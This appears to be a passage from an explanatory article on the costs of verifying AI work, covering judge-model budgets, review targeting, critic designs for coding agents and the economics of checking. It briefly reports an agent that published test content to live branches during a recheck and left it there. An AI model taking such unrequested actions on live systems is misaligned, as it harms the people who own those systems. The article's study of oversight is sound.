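A weak model can't always catch up with a strong one by retrying. If 80% of the strong model's first attempts are correct, but only 70% of the weak model's accepted answers are, no number of attempts will close the gap. The models in the study are old, but the argument doesn't depend on which models are used. Most of the difference between weak and strong models came from problems with poor tests, so improving the tests would help more than adding attempts.

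False rejections do less harm here, because they usually only require another attempt. Most of Liu and colleagues' 28 faulty checks erred this way, rejecting correct work. But finding such faults takes skilled labour, and the team had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

### A monthly budget

Having people review all 10,000 of the company's monthly deliverables at $86 each would cost $860,000 a month. The company could instead rely on the judge model's verdicts and pay people only for calibration and audits. The judge's price here is an assumption.

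| Item | Quantity | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Calibration labels | 200 | $86 | $17,200 |
| Audits of accepted work | 130 | $86 | $11,180 |
| Total | | | $33,380 |

This saves $826,620 a month, but the judge also lets through 1,200 faulty deliverables. If these cost the company more than about $690 each on average, the saving is gone. If people also review the 3,400 deliverables the judge rejects, the bill rises to $325,780 and the break-even loss falls to about $445 per faulty deliverable.

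The cost of the judge and the labels has little effect on these thresholds. A judge that cost $5 per deliverable would lower the first threshold only to about $650. Having a second expert label every calibration item would add $17,200. But a random calibration sample of 200 already contains about 130 acceptances, so the company may not need the separate audits. The calibration labels cost only 2% as much as full review, so the limit on how many labels a judge can replace does not greatly reduce the savings.

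The accuracy of the human reviewers matters much more. The $690 threshold holds only if they catch every fault. If they miss 20%, full review would let through 800 faulty deliverables, and using the judge would let through only 400 more. The break-even loss would then be about $2,070.

An average loss can also hide rare disasters. Suppose 1,188 of the 1,200 wrongly accepted deliverables do no harm and the other 12 cost $100,000 each. The average loss is $1,000, so the company loses money overall. The budget also leaves out the cost of writing rubrics, testing the judge and redoing rejected work.

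### Which work is worth reviewing

The company can review some groups of deliverables and skip others. The average cost of finding one faulty deliverable is the cost of a review divided by the faulty share of the group. In the earlier escalation example, half of the judge's 600 doubtful acceptances were faulty, compared with 15% of its 6,000 confident ones, so finding one fault takes about two reviews in the first group and about seven in the second.

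| Accepted work | Cost of reviewing it all | Faulty deliverables | Cost per faulty deliverable found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful (600) | $51,600 | 300 | $172 |
| Confident (6,000) | $516,000 | 900 | $573 |

If a faulty deliverable costs $300, the company should review the doubtful acceptances and only a sample of the confident ones. If the cost is $1,000, it should review both groups in full.

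Reviewing every rejection is harder to justify. It would cost $292,400 and recover 600 good deliverables, or $487 each. An expert could produce a new one for less, at $361.

### Which checks improve an agent's work

Feedback during the work can improve a single attempt, unlike retrying until a judge accepts the result. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. They ran seven models on about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each.

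In some designs, the agent was told at the start to test its work, and in others it was reminded along the way. In a third group, when the agent tried to finish, it was either asked to recheck its work or had its claim to be done rejected. In the last group, a separate, cheaper model acted as a critic. It started afresh with the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four versions it also saw the full record of the agent's work. It ran its own tests and sent back its findings, but couldn't change the work. The table gives the range of average results within each group. Accuracy is in percentage points, and a cost of 1 means no change.

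| Design | Accuracy, Terminal-Bench | Accuracy, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Rejecting the claim to be done | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

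The critic improved accuracy the most for its cost. Rejecting the agent's claim to be done also raised average accuracy, but at a much higher cost. One version increased the average cost on SWE-bench by about half and left accuracy unchanged for four of the seven models. The five designs that only asked for a recheck before finishing did little on SWE-bench, except for one that stepped in earlier and gained 4.1 points.

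Rechecking can damage good work. One agent, asked to recheck a website deployment, published test content to the live branches and left it there, failing a task it had passed without the extra check. The critic did better because it tried cases the agent hadn't considered. When the agent translated a COBOL program into Python, its own tests all passed, but the critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the original didn't. The agent fixed the fault and passed the task.

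Adding critics helped a little. On Terminal-Bench, using four critics instead of one raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.8%. It also raised the cost per attempt from $0.47 to $0.62, or about $5 for each additional task solved. Four successive rounds with one critic reached 66.1% but cost $0.77 per attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also had people compare games, 3D scenes and other visual work. Participants preferred work made with a critic to work made with no added check, while initial instructions and reminders made the work slightly less popular. The small differences between designs are uncertain, because one attempt changes a model's score by more than a percentage point. Faults in SWE-bench's tests also affect the scores on that benchmark.

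If the company's share of good work rose from 60% to 66% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge's false acceptances would fall from 1,200 to 1,020 a month. A critic that costs a few cents could therefore pay for itself even without additional human review.

### If doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will increasingly limit what AI is worth. They assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but that the cost of verifying the result can't fall as quickly because it depends on human time, experience and waiting to see how things turn out. In their model, the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

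| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work safely | AI does the work and nobody knows if it is right |
| Hard to automate | People do the work and others can check it | People rely on skill that is hard to measure |

This would explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can judge the output in seconds. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check harder work. Junior staff learn by doing routine tasks, which AI is taking over, and experienced staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them.

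The main danger is in the top right of the table, where a company can profit from unverified work while others bear the losses. Suppose a faulty deliverable does $1,000 of damage, of which the company pays $300. Its 1,200 false acceptances then cost it $360,000 a month, less than the $826,620 it saves on review. But the total damage is $1.2 million a month, which is more than the savings.

Verification also gets cheaper. A proof checker can replace the reading of a long proof, and a critic model can find a bug for cents. But Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both tend to miss the same errors. Evidence that judge models make correlated errors supports this, but it applies much less to proof checkers and to tests that run the work. Catalini and colleagues also don't think a widening gap is inevitable. They recommend investing in better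 monitoring tools, trusted reference data and training for human reviewers, and adopting rules that make companies liable for the harm they cause.

In the calculations with GDPval, review makes up most of GPT-5.5's cost only on the assumption that it still takes an expert 109 minutes. Tools that pointed the expert to the doubtful parts of a report could reduce that time, although the expert might then miss faults elsewhere.

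If the company only needs to know its error rate, human time also doesn't have to grow with the amount of work. Its 330 calibration labels and audits cost $2.84 per deliverable at 10,000 deliverables a month, and would cost $0.28 at 100,000. But at 100,000, the same judge would let through 12,000 faulty deliverables a month, and reviewers would find only a few dozen of them in the sample.
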